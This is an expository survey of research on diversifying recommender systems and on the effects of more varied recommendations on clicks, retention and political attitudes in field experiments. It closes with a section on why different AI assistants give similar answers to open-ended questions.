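Widening each list can make the lists more alike, as with the four readers earlier. Suppose one viewer's history is 70% romance and 30% action, and another's is the reverse. A recommender optimized only for accuracy gives the first viewer only romances and the second only action films. Calibration gives each viewer a list that matches the mix in their history. The average genre entropy of the two lists rises from 0 to 0.61, while the aggregate entropy stays at 0.69, so by the entropy identity the difference between the lists falls from 0.69 to 0.08. Steck's blend would reduce it further, because it moves both lists towards the same target.

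Some methods instead diversify recommendations across the whole catalogue. *FairMatch* (2020) re-ranks lists to increase the number of distinct items recommended across all users. *A Graph-based Approach for Mitigating Multi-sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) compared several such re-rankers on film and music data. All of them increased the number of distinct items but generally lost some precision, because the most relevant items were already at the top of the original lists.

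Raising coverage requires users' lists to differ, but only slightly. If 1,000 users all receive the same ten items, the system recommends ten items in total. If it replaces the last item on each list with a different obscure one for each user, the total rises to 1,009, but any two users still share nine of their ten items. Counting only items that reach at least five users, as the 2021 paper also does, makes it harder to raise coverage this way.

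| Method | What it acts on | Difference between people |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaving | Within-person diversity, by topic | Can fall, since everyone gets a similar spread of topics |
| Redundancy removal | Within-person diversity | No direct control |
| Maximal marginal relevance | Within-person diversity | No direct control |
| Determinantal point process | Within-person diversity | No direct control; random draws make lists differ by chance |
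| Calibration | Within-person diversity, which can rise or fall | Can fall, as in the example above |
| Exploration | Within-person diversity over time | No direct control |
| Coverage re-ranking | Aggregate concentration | Rises indirectly, sometimes very little |

To directly increase differences between people's recommendations, a method would have to compare each user's list with other users' lists and penalize overlap. None of the methods in the table does this.

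### Normative measures for news

The Fragmentation score for news does compare different people's lists, though a publisher may want a low score. In *RADio*, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024) include it in a set of scores for judging a news recommender against a publisher's view of its role in a democracy. They call this normative diversity, to distinguish it from simple dissimilarity between articles.

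Each score measures how much the make-up of a recommendation list differs from a reference, using the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With base-2 logarithms, the score ranges from 0 to 1. Articles near the top count for more because readers are more likely to see them. In a list of ten, the first article gets 34% of the weight and the last gets 3%.

- **Calibration** compares the topics or reading difficulty of the list with the reader's history.
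- **Fragmentation** compares the news events in different readers' lists.
- **Activation** compares how emotional the recommended articles are with the available supply.
- **Representation** compares the political viewpoints in the list with that supply.
- **Alternative Voices** does the same for the presence of people from minority groups.

The desirable scores depend on the publisher's aims. *RADio* uses four models of democracy from the earlier *Recommenders with a mission*. A liberal recommender follows readers' own interests, so its Fragmentation can be high. A participatory one is meant to get citizens to follow the same issues and a deliberative one to get them to debate those issues, so both need low Fragmentation. The models also differ in how much space they give each viewpoint. If 80% of political coverage mentions a large party and 20% a small one, a participatory recommender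 keeps that ratio and a deliberative one gives them equal space. A critical recommender, which promotes rarely heard voices, reverses the ratio.

A divergence shows how far a list is from its reference but not in which direction. In the two-party example, without the weighting for position, a list that gives the parties equal space has a Representation score of 0.27. A list that mentions only the large party has a similar score, 0.33, although it does the opposite of what a deliberative publisher wants. *Democratizing News Recommenders* therefore says that no score is inherently good or bad. *D-RDW* (2025) sets target values and ranks algorithms by how close their scores come to them.

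The scores also depend on software that labels the articles. For the Alternative Voices score, Vrijenhoek and colleagues counted a person as a minority voice if the software could not link the name to a Wikipedia page, which measures obscurity more than membership of a minority. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron, 2025) adapts the scores to framing, such as whether an article treats immigration as an economic matter or a security one. Its recommender can favour articles framed differently from those a reader has clicked on. But the frame classifier labelled only 67% of articles correctly in its original test set and 53% in a Portuguese one, so some of the variety the recommender adds may come from labelling errors.

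## What diversification did to clicks, satisfaction and retention

Only a live test can show whether people like a more varied list or consume different things because of it. In such tests, the effect of diversification on clicks has ranged from a slight increase to a drop of more than a third. Effects on retention (whether people keep coming back) have been tiny or hard to attribute to variety. Researchers have rarely checked whether diversification made different people's consumption more similar or less similar.

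### Clicks at NU.nl and pass Culture

The Dutch news site NU.nl and the French culture app pass Culture both diversified personalized lists, with opposite results. At NU.nl, Verachtert and colleagues randomly divided readers into four equal groups for two weeks in January 2025. One group got the usual recommendations, one got topic interleaving, and two got redundancy removal. The system compared articles using embeddings from BERT, a language model, for one removal group and TF-IDF, an older method that represents an article by its words and gives rare words more weight, for the other.

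| NU.nl group | Intra-list similarity | Most common number of topics in a list of five | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diversification | 0.17 | 2 (40% of lists) | 11.61% |
| Topic interleaving | 0.16 | 5 (70% of lists) | 10.74% |
| Removal with TF-IDF | 0.13 | 2 (40% of lists) | 11.62% |
| Removal with BERT | 0.11 | 3 (50% of lists) | 11.91% |

Removal with BERT therefore raised the click-through rate by a relative 2.6%, while interleaving lowered it by 7.5%. These relative changes are more informative than the rates themselves, because the paper must have counted clicks or views in different ways. Its daily traffic figures imply rates of about 6% or less everywhere the lists appeared.

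Removal with TF-IDF cut similarity by about a quarter but left clicks unchanged, so less similarity did not always bring more clicks. The similarity scores favour the BERT version, because the researchers calculated them with the embeddings that version used to choose articles.

Interleaving and TF-IDF removal recommended sport about equally often, but sport's share of clicks differed substantially between the two groups. Verachtert and colleagues suggest this is because interleaving recommended sport to everyone, while TF-IDF removal recommended it mostly to people who follow it.

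The French government wants the pass Culture app to broaden young people's cultural habits, but most bookings are for books and cinema, and very few are for theatre, dance or museums. Ibrahim and colleagues tested more diverse recommendations on the app for ten days with about 400,000 users. The click rate fell from 0.54% to 0.34% when a determinantal point process, which favours sets of dissimilar items, chose the recommendations using personal relevance scores, and to 0.29% when it gave every item the same score.

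The app measured diversity by how new each recommendation was to the user, on a scale up to 6.5. A new category of activity added 2.5 points, a new type of venue added 2, and a new subcategory, venue or genre added less. The average diversity score rose from 3.13 to 3.51 (12%) with the relevance scores and to 3.59 (15%) without them.

These scores describe what the app showed, and the fall in clicks may have outweighed the gain in novelty. If the items people clicked were as new to them as the items on their lists, the total novelty of clicked items would have fallen by 29% for the same number of recommendations (from 0.54 × 3.13 to 0.34 × 3.51). The clicked items would have needed an average score of about 5 to make up for the lost clicks. The researchers reported neither the novelty of clicked items nor bookings, so we can't tell from the test whether anyone's habits broadened.

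### Why clicks rose on one service and fell on the other

The most obvious difference is how far down the ranking each system could go. NU.nl had 150 to 300 recent articles to recommend at any time, but for a list of five, the removal method used only the ten most relevant, so every article it showed was a good match. pass Culture chose 60 items from 1,000, so it could include much weaker matches. NU.nl's interleaving also fits this explanation, because it went as far down the ranking as necessary to find another topic.

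This made the weight on relevance less important at NU.nl. At pass Culture, the relevance scores were the main protection against poor matches, and variety easily outweighed them. They still helped, since dropping them reduced clicks by another 14% and raised the diversity score by only 2%.

The final order of pass Culture's recommendations may have made things worse. NU.nl kept the remaining articles in order of relevance, so the closest matches stayed at the top, but pass Culture sorted its chosen items by popularity, apparently in all three groups. Sorting by popularity does little harm when all 60 items suit the user, but when many don't, it can put a popular but unsuitable item first and a good match near the bottom.

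The explanation is plausible because reading a free article is a smaller commitment than booking a play, but it is untested because nobody has varied these three factors separately.

Mark Wilhelm and colleagues described a determinantal method for YouTube in 2018, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite it as the closest precedent for their own. Pinterest later used a determinantal method without a detectable loss of engagement, so the pass Culture result does not show that such methods always reduce clicks.

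### Measured and perceived variety

Two months after the NU.nl experiment, Verachtert and colleagues asked readers about a page of 20 personalized articles in the site's app. Everyone received lists diversified with BERT in the first week and ordinary lists in the second. Readers rated the diversified lists as more relevant (3.69 out of 5, against 3.38) but not as more varied (3.48, against 3.67, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance).

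This survey was not a randomized experiment, so differences in the news from week to week could have affected the answers. Only about 180 of the roughly 11,000 people surveyed each week responded. The result is still plausible, because two general news stories with very different embeddings may seem similar to readers, whereas a switch from politics to sport is obvious. The survey did not include interleaving, which switched topics most often.

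People's expectations also affect how much variety they perceive. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (Sun, Akella and colleagues, 2023) describes a six-week experiment with 1,859 active users of MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender. One group got an extra row of broad recommendations, and another got the row and a slider to control how broad the recommendations were. The control group's page did not change, but a message told its members they might see different films.

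A later survey asked people to rate, on a five-point scale, whether the new system showed a narrower or broader set of films. Among people with varied tastes, the control group averaged 3.47, although nothing had changed for them. The group with the extra row averaged 3.63 and the group with the slider 3.54. Each average comes from about 40 people, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The gap was wider among people with narrower tastes, where the control group averaged 3.07, the extra-row group 3.36 and the slider group 3.53.

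Lower intra-list similarity therefore does not show that users notice more variety. When users do report more variety, they may be responding to the platform's own announcement.

### From exposure to consumption

*Designing Inclusive Platforms* reports an experiment on how more varied suggestions affected what people chose on Pinterest, where users save images they like. The experiment ran for a month in spring 2023 with 638,683 users in six countries. When someone clicked on a fashion image, Pinterest suggested similar ones, which tended to show people with similar skin tones. For the treatment group, a determinantal point process spread the suggestions more evenly across four ranges of skin tone.

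Images of people in the two darker skin-tone ranges received 33% more exposure, and users saved about 15% more of them. The entropy of each user's saves across the four ranges also rose by 15%. Total saves rose by 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3% to +4%. The paper describes engagement as stable, but the interval includes a loss of about 3%, which a platform of this size would take seriously.

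Saves of these images rose only about half as much as their exposure. Dividing saves by exposure gives roughly 13% fewer saves per appearance. The paper reports a higher save rate when it analyses individual queries, so the result depends on how one averages.

With the extra variety, total saves rose by 11% among users who, before the test, were in the top fifth both for the variety of skin tones they had seen and for how often they saved images of darker-skinned people. Everyone else's saves fell slightly, by an amount that could be chance. For the first group, diversification worked much like better personalization, because it made what they already wanted easier to find.

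A second experiment, with about 838,000 users, added variety in body type. The entropy of saves across body types rose by 37%, and total saves changed by 0.1%, with an interval from about −1.4% to +1.6%. This is stronger evidence that a recommender can add variety without losing many saves.

In the Associated Press newsletter study, Sun and colleagues found that what readers clicked closely followed what they were shown. The researchers randomly assigned 120 American readers on POPROX, a research platform, to three groups for five weeks in 2025. One group's newsletters matched only each reader's topics. The other two groups' newsletters also matched the agency's balance of domestic and world news, and for one of these groups, a language model rewrote some headlines to connect them with the reader's interests. Compared with matching topics alone, also matching the news balance reduced the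 mismatch with the agency's balance by 97% in what readers saw and 93% in what they clicked.

Rewriting headlines did not significantly improve the balance further. Rewrites that mentioned a related story the reader had already clicked on raised the odds of a click by about 42%, but the system found a suitable story for only 10% of articles. Neither treatment significantly changed total clicks, but only 67 of the 120 readers clicked on anything, so the study could have missed a sizeable change. Only 28 people answered any of its surveys, too few to establish an effect on satisfaction.

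Most apps, unlike newsletters, let readers reach articles that were not recommended to them, which weakens the link between what is recommended and what people read. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, analysed six months of records from a mobile news app. Only 11.3% of clicks were on articles in the user's recommendation list for that day, compared with 9.1% expected by chance. People's clicks were also more concentrated by category than their recommendations, even after adjusting for the smaller number of clicks. The study was observational, but it suggests that diversifying one list in such an app would not change most of what people read.

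People who use a service heavily may respond more to diverse recommendations. *The Effects of Diversity in Algorithmic Recommendations on Digital Content Consumption* (Chen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a field experiment that made recommendations more diverse. According to the summary in *Designing Inclusive Platforms*, active users discovered more content, but overall engagement did not change.

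### Retention

People with varied habits tend to stay on a platform longer, which gives companies reason to hope that variety improves retention. *Designing Inclusive Platforms* reports this pattern on Pinterest and cites *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) for a similar one among music listeners. These are correlations, and a love of music may lead someone both to listen widely and to keep using the service.

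The way platforms measure variety can also create a correlation between variety and retention. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, counts the categories in which a user has given enough positive feedback over seven days, and finds that people with higher counts have better retention. But people who open the app more often have more chances to give feedback, so the count would rise with retention even if variety had no effect.

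Kuaishou has also run an experiment, described in *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The platform occasionally inserts a random video into people's feeds. Ordinary records mainly show how people respond to videos the recommender has chosen for them, while responses to random videos can reveal interests it has missed. The new system trains one model on ordinary records and another on responses to random videos. It ranks videos with the second model, which also learns from the first wherever the first predicts better.

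In a test of the new system on 10% of traffic, the number of daily users rose by 0.069%, the company's main retention measure by 0.029%, and the number of categories per user by 0.097%. Variety and retention can therefore rise together, but the test does not show that variety caused the gain in retention. People also finished 0.28% more videos, so the new system may have kept them by predicting their preferences better.

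Ordinary experiments can miss some long-term benefits of exploration. Suppose half of a platform's users receive unfamiliar videos and one of these becomes popular. The recommender will soon show it to the other half too, so both groups benefit and the comparison shows no difference. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, solved this by splitting the videos as well as the users, so that each group saw only its own share of the catalogue. They all worked for Google, and the paper describes the platform only as a short-video service with billions of users, so it is presumably YouTube.

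For one group, the system reserved some places for new or little-watched videos. A video stopped qualifying once it had enough positive interactions. Over the next three months, about 50% more videos than in the control group reached each of several thresholds, from 10,000 to 10 million positive interactions.

To test whether a larger stock of successful videos matters to users, the researchers hid a random share of the catalogue from some people for four weeks. They used a model based on past surveys to predict who was satisfied. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. The experiment leaves a gap in the argument, because hiding videos at random also removes established favourites, and losing those may harm users much more than gaining newly discovered videos helps them.

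A six-week test of another exploration method gave more direct evidence. The number of satisfied daily users rose steadily compared with the control group, and people responded positively to 1.25% more topics. Su and colleagues suggest that users discovered new interests, but also that people on this service prefer fresh videos.

At MovieLens, the effect depended on people's existing tastes. People with narrow tastes logged in 8.3 times a month if they had the slider, compared with 5.7 times in the control group. The difference persisted for three months after the slider disappeared, at 6.2 logins against 4.3. People with varied tastes saved 0.69 films per visit to watch later if they had the slider, compared with 1.03 if they didn't. The researchers compared many measures, so some of these differences may be chance. A prominent new feature could also have attracted people regardless of how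 varied its films were.

Evidence over longer periods is weaker. Pinterest introduced its skin-tone change for everyone in May 2023. Nine months later, people's saves were still more varied than the control group's had been, but less varied than the treatment group's during the experiment. Total engagement was stable. By then no control group remained, so other changes to the platform or its users could explain the difference. *Designing Inclusive Platforms* therefore calls this analysis exploratory.

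### When the recommender learns the wrong thing

Recommenders keep training on people's behaviour, so a temporary change in what they show can alter what they recommend later. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a 2022 campaign on a Chinese short-video platform. The campaign aimed to reduce late-night use, not to increase diversity, but it used a similar mechanism. The platform raised the scores of videos that would otherwise have ranked too low to appear. In these videos, 28 celebrities told viewers it was time to sleep. The boost applied between 1 and 5 a.m. and ended for each person after one reminder.

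During the campaign week, late-night use in the treatment group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had underestimated how much some people liked celebrities. These users' responses to the reminders became training data, and the recommender then recommended more celebrity videos. The experiment needs replication because the effects are surprisingly large for a single clip, and only 18% of the treatment group received one, compared with 2% of the control group.

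The same process could undo diversification. Suppose a news site promotes articles on ten unfamiliar topics and a reader clicks only on the crime stories. The recommender may then fill the reader's list with crime, so a measure intended to add variety creates a new narrow interest. A test that ended with the promotion would measure the temporary variety but not the later narrowing.

### Which results companies publish

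Platforms ran or took part in most of these experiments and influenced which results became public. A company has more reason to publish a change that improved both variety and engagement than one that failed. The largest loss in the tests above came from pass Culture, a public programme whose purpose is to broaden people's habits.

The Kuaishou result shows why selective publication matters. Its gains in daily users and retention only just reach statistical significance. If a change had no real effect, chance would produce a gain as convincing as either of these about once in 80 tests, and a large platform may run far more tests than that. Zhang and colleagues write that most changes to mature recommenders have negligible or negative effects on long-term engagement, so many failures presumably go unpublished.

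Nobody can calculate the size of this bias without knowing how many tests went unpublished. Small published gains in retention therefore deserve more suspicion than large, direct changes in what people saw, because large changes are unlikely to occur by chance. The results are also harder to judge because the Kuaishou paper does not report how long its experiment lasted, and the Pinterest paper omits the underlying levels of engagement.

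### Whether people became more alike

None of the seven tests in this table measured between-person difference.

| Test | Exposure | Consumption | Clicks or use | Satisfaction | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NU.nl | Similarity and topics in lists | Clicks by topic | Clicks | Survey, not randomized | No |
| pass Culture | Novelty and spread of lists | No | Clicks | No | No |
| Pinterest | Skin tones and body types | Entropy of saves | Saves | Images hidden by users | Days of use in the test month; nine-month follow-up without a control group |
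| Google | No | Topics per user; number of successful videos | Positive interactions | Predicted by a model | Satisfied daily users |
| Kuaishou | Concentration by category | Categories per user | Plays and watch time | No | Yes |
| POPROX | Domestic and world balance | The same balance in clicks | Clicks | 28 volunteers | No |
| MovieLens | No | Variety of films rated | Ratings and time on site | Survey; films saved | Logins |

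Google's count of successful videos comes closest to measuring aggregate concentration. The number of huge hits grew by about the same proportion as the number of moderate successes, so the count does not show that attention became more evenly spread.

The designs of some tests suggest that diversification made people's recommendations more alike, at least by category. NU.nl has six topics, and 70% of interleaved lists contained five of them, so any two of those lists shared at least four topics. The most common ordinary list covered only two. MovieLens grouped its films into 24 clusters. At the broadest setting, each of the first three pages had exactly one film from every cluster, so everyone saw the same mix of clusters, though the films could be entirely different.

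POPROX moved readers towards the same balance of domestic and world news, both in what they saw and in what they clicked. Readers who are all close to the same balance are also close to one another, but they may not have become more alike, because readers in the control group could have shared a different balance, such as too much domestic news.

Platforms could use records they already have to find out whether diversification made people's choices more alike. Pinterest, for example, has calculated the entropy of each user's saves. Subtracting the average of these figures from the entropy of all users' saves combined would measure how much users differ from one another. Pinterest could then compare that difference between the treatment and control groups.

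## Whether more varied feeds changed political opinions

More varied feeds have sometimes made people slightly less hostile towards the other political party, but have rarely changed their views on political issues. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where researchers randomly changed people's feeds for up to six months. Such tests are unusual. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommenders and polarization, found that researchers judge a redesigned system more often by what it recommends than by whether polarization falls.

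The experiments also changed feeds in different ways. Some added news from the other side, some removed material from the user's own side, and some moved insults lower in the feed. Moving insults lower can leave the mix of viewpoints about the same.

### Adding opposing news and removing like-minded posts

Ro'ee Levy's *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021) describes an experiment that offered Facebook users subscriptions to either liberal or conservative news outlets, chosen at random. About 17,600 people answered a follow-up survey roughly two months later. Users who subscribed to outlets with opposing political views saw more of those outlets' posts and visited their websites more often, although Facebook's algorithm showed them fewer posts from these outlets than from ones that matched their views.

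Researchers often measure hostility between parties with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 to 100. The gap between someone's ratings of the two parties measures affective polarization. Levy's experiment narrowed the gap by about one point, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). Levy found no evidence that the outlets' leanings changed people's opinions on political issues.

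*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run with Meta, Facebook's owner, on about 23,000 users over three months around the 2020 US election. For the treatment group, Facebook cut posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. These users saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but the change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of their attitudes, including dislike of the other party, extremity of views and belief in false claims.

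In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants in total on a video site they built to resemble YouTube. Some people got politically balanced recommendations and others got slanted ones. The recommendations affected which videos people watched but had little effect on their policy views. The main limitation is that people used the site only briefly.

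Heitz and colleagues found more encouraging results with a news app. In *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy* (2022), they compared recommendations optimized for diversity with ones optimized for users' preferences. Users found the two about equally useful, and diverse recommendations were associated with greater tolerance of opposing views, especially among conservatives. But people can tolerate a view more without moving towards it, so their opinions on the issues may not have changed.

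### The Bluesky experiment

On most platforms, outside researchers can only adjust a feed that the company has already ranked, but Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets anyone build a feed. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady et al., 2026) used this to test three feeds over the eight weeks around the 2024 US election. The study recruited 2,000 active users who identified as Democrats or Republicans, of whom 1,475 completed it. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the feeds.

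One feed showed the newest posts first. Another ranked posts by how likely each user was predicted to engage with them, as large platforms do. The third, called "diversified extremity", used the same predictions but adjusted the ranking of posts about politics and social issues. It promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic posts and posts by anyone who had already posted more than five times that day.

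A pilot version of the formula adjusted rankings gently, multiplying the logarithm of a post's likes by 1.02 if the post was purely constructive and by 0.965 if it was purely toxic. A purely toxic post therefore needed about 1,480 likes to rank as high as a purely constructive one with 1,000. In simulated feeds of 250 posts, this reduced the number of toxic posts from about 11 to 7.

The "diversified" feed reduced the influence of a few extreme and very active users over what everyone saw. It did not select posts because they expressed opposing views. Bluesky's users also lean left, so conservative viewpoints could remain rare in all three feeds. The experiment is therefore a better test of reducing toxicity than of increasing the variety of viewpoints.

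The engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it, according to Northwestern University's press release, *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content*. The diversified feed showed less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, but also slightly less of the constructive content it was supposed to promote. Brady and colleagues found that people who post very often write more constructive posts as well as more toxic ones, so demoting these people removed some of both. About a tenth of the posts that the software labelled constructive also expressed outrage, and the engagement feed favoured those.

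After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. The number of logins did not differ between the groups, but this is weak evidence that people would keep using Bluesky with a diversified feed, because the study required participants to log in twice a day. Both groups engaged with toxic posts at about the same rate.

**Perceptions of other people.** The engagement feed made users think that their own network was more hostile to the other party. Before the election, it also lowered their estimates of how acceptable other users found toxic posts by 5.2 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the chronological feed. The diversified feed raised these estimates by 3.4 points compared with the engagement feed. This made them more accurate, because others minded toxic posts less than users had thought.

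Each week, participants gave their views on abortion, immigration, guns, the environment, taxes on the rich and public health insurance. The feeds made no detectable difference to how extreme these views were. After the election, average extremity was 0.18 points higher on a 100-point scale with the diversified feed than with the engagement feed (95% confidence interval −1.16 to +1.53). Brady and colleagues treated this outcome as exploratory, but the estimate is precise enough to make an average effect of more than about 1.5 points in either direction unlikely.

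### Whether people will follow the other side

Levy's method depends on people being willing to follow outlets they disagree with. *Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2026) tested this with more than 3,000 US Facebook users over five weeks in early 2025. Participants said they wanted to follow news pages that were less partisan than the ones they followed. Most said they usually started following a page because someone had shared one of its posts or Facebook had recommended it.

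Some participants saw a list of the outlets they already followed and 12 popular ones they did not, chosen from across the political spectrum. They could follow or unfollow each with a single click. They received no new information and no payment for making changes, but 71% followed or unfollowed at least one outlet. They added 1.9 outlets on average, compared with 0.09 among people who received ratings of outlets' reliability without the list.

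Across the groups that used the list, the share of pages from the other side more than tripled, and the changes lasted at least until the final survey four weeks later. Following a page through the list also more than doubled people's chance of visiting that outlet's website in the next month. The list strongly influenced people's choices, since only 6.3% of those who received it without extra information added outlets that were not on it.

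The experiment probably made people's news more alike in overall leaning, even as each person's selection became more varied. Left-leaning and right-leaning selections both moved towards the centre, mostly because people added outlets from the other side. The same happens in the earlier example of four readers who all switch to a broader list. Braghieri and colleagues did not test whether political attitudes changed, because they designed the study to explain what people follow.

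### Experiments that changed attitudes

The longest of these experiments found a small reduction in hostility. Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. They tested five algorithms against the platforms' own rankings. One replaced political posts with posts that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value. Another added posts from 95 credible news outlets with varied political leanings, until they made up as much as 15% of the feed.

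Across all five algorithms, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points. People felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. The algorithm that added news had one of the larger effects, but its users reported worse experiences on the platforms, and their knowledge of the news did not improve.

The result is uncertain. The study had ten main outcomes, and if the algorithms affected none of them and the outcomes were independent, about 40% of such studies would still find at least one significant result at the 5% level. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey. But chance is a less likely explanation because other experiments have found effects of similar size. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2024) changed how many hostile political posts people saw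 on X for a week. Stray and colleagues put the resulting fall in hostility at about 2.1 points.

X is also where a feed has most clearly changed political opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted opinions in a conservative direction, most clearly on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Affective polarization did not change. The study involved nearly 5,000 people, and the shift persisted after users returned to the chronological feed, according to a press release, Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026).

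This experiment shows that a feed can change opinions within weeks, although it did not test diversification. Where other experiments found no change, that result therefore needs to be explained by what they altered or whom they studied.

### Why attitudes moved so little

People also learn about politics from conversations, television and other websites, so even a large change to one feed can have little effect on the total mix. If Facebook supplies a fifth of someone's political information and an experiment replaces a third of that, only about 7% of the total changes. The browser extension that Stray and colleagues used also could not change feeds in phone apps, where most social media use takes place.

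People also had firm views before the experiments began. Someone who has opposed abortion for twenty years has probably heard most of the arguments on both sides, so a few more articles add little new. The Bluesky study recruited only people who identified with a party, and asked about long-running disputes. The effects on X were clearest for some newer subjects, such as the Trump investigations, on which opinions may have been less settled. This comparison is only suggestive, since the two experiments also used different feeds.

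Whether a change to a feed affects opinions probably depends more on the type of material than on how long the change lasts. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect on hostility after a week, and six months of different changes did not produce a larger one. Demoting insults gives people less reason to dislike their opponents but no new arguments about taxes or guns. Even people who see news from the other side may mainly learn that its supporters are more reasonable than they expected, which would explain why Levy found that feelings changed but opinions did not.

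### What experiments on individuals can miss

The opposing view is that these experiments must underestimate the effect of a platform changing its feed for everyone. An experiment compares people with the new feed to people with the old one. If politicians become angrier because anger spreads well online, both groups hear the angrier speeches, so comparing them doesn't reveal this effect. The same problem affected tests of exploration, where a video that became popular in one group soon reached the other.

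Stray and colleagues expect that their algorithms would have a larger effect if platforms adopted them. Less polarized users tend to share less polarizing posts, which would change what their friends see. Journalists, politicians and other creators would also have a reason to write posts that the new ranking favours. Both arguments are plausible, but the experiment could not test either. A stronger test would randomly assign whole communities to the new feed or the old one and compare them.

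The effects on individual users may not keep growing. Stray and colleagues argue that users adjust to a new algorithm within about three months, so their six-month test probably captured most of the direct effect. If so, a much larger long-run effect would have to come from changes in other people's behaviour or in the supply of posts.

On X, switching the algorithm on changed people's opinions, but switching it off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that people follow new accounts that the algorithm shows them, and those accounts remain in a chronological feed. The Meta experiments of 2020 changed the feeds of people who had already used Facebook's algorithm for years. These changes did not undo existing polarization, but the algorithm could still have contributed to it earlier.

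### Less polarization and less variety

A fall in polarization does not show whether opinions have become more or less varied. Affective polarization is about feelings, so two people can come to dislike each other less while disagreeing as much as before. Polarization of opinion is about how far apart people's positions are and whether they form opposing camps. Variety of opinion also depends on how many different positions people hold. Three imaginary populations show the difference, with positions on a 100-point scale:

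| Positions | Average distance between two people | Number of equally common positions |
|---|---|---|
| Half at 10, half at 90 | 40 | 2 |
| A fifth each at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 | 32 | 5 |
| Everyone at 50 | 0 | 1 |

If the first population became like the second, people would be closer together on average, but their opinions would be more varied. If it became like the third, polarization and variety would both disappear. A report that polarization had fallen therefore wouldn't show whether variety had increased or disappeared.

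Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict more constructive without enforcing consensus. Their main measure suits that aim because it covers feelings towards the parties. But an algorithm that favours posts both parties approve of could also discourage creators from defending unpopular positions, which might reduce variety along with hostility.

Average changes in opinion also don't show whether people's opinions became more alike. On X, opinions moved in a conservative direction, which would have brought them closer together if liberals had moved further than conservatives, but left them as far apart as before if everyone had moved by the same amount. The extremity scores from Bluesky don't show this either, because they treat strong support and strong opposition alike. Comparing the full spread of answers between the groups would show whether a feed had made opinions more alike.

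The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes an experiment with about 1,500 participants in which researchers changed how a feed selected and ranked posts. The experiment found both less polarization and more agreement. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* reports that such changes can increase both consensus and factual understanding. This kind of convergence is an improvement when a question has a correct answer. But people disagree about how much to tax the rich partly because they value different things, so convergence on that question could mean that some reasonable positions had lost their supporters.

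## Why different users of assistants read similar answers

Two people who ask an assistant the same open-ended question usually get similar answers, often even when they use different assistants. The models behind these assistants learned from much of the same text, and later training and default settings make their most likely answers even more likely. A few models also serve a large number of people. Researchers disagree about how much each cause contributes.

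### How similar the answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* compared answers from 25 models to 100 open-ended questions, with 50 answers per model to each question. It measured similarity with embeddings, on a scale where identical texts score 1. For 79% of the model-question pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two versions of the Chinese model Qwen both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Rephrasing a question did not reliably make the answers more varied, because paraphrases also produced word-for-word overlaps.

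The original paper compared these scores with those for pairs of answers to unrelated questions, which were between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same question would score much higher than that, because they share a topic and vocabulary. Using the original models' answers, they looked at pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The original paper's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the raw scores suggest.

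Counting ideas avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Among answers that offered only one metaphor, the figure was 85%. If two users each received one of these single-metaphor answers at random, both would get a river about 72% of the time. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics tested, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity, so human writers might converge on it too. The researchers ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that most of the "human" answers came from language models.

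In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared answers from models with answers from people. They took 390 prompts in 13 languages from an existing dataset, in which about three volunteers had answered each prompt, and collected answers to the same prompts from 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download.

| Two answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
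|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From two different models | 0.750 |
| From two different people | 0.657 |

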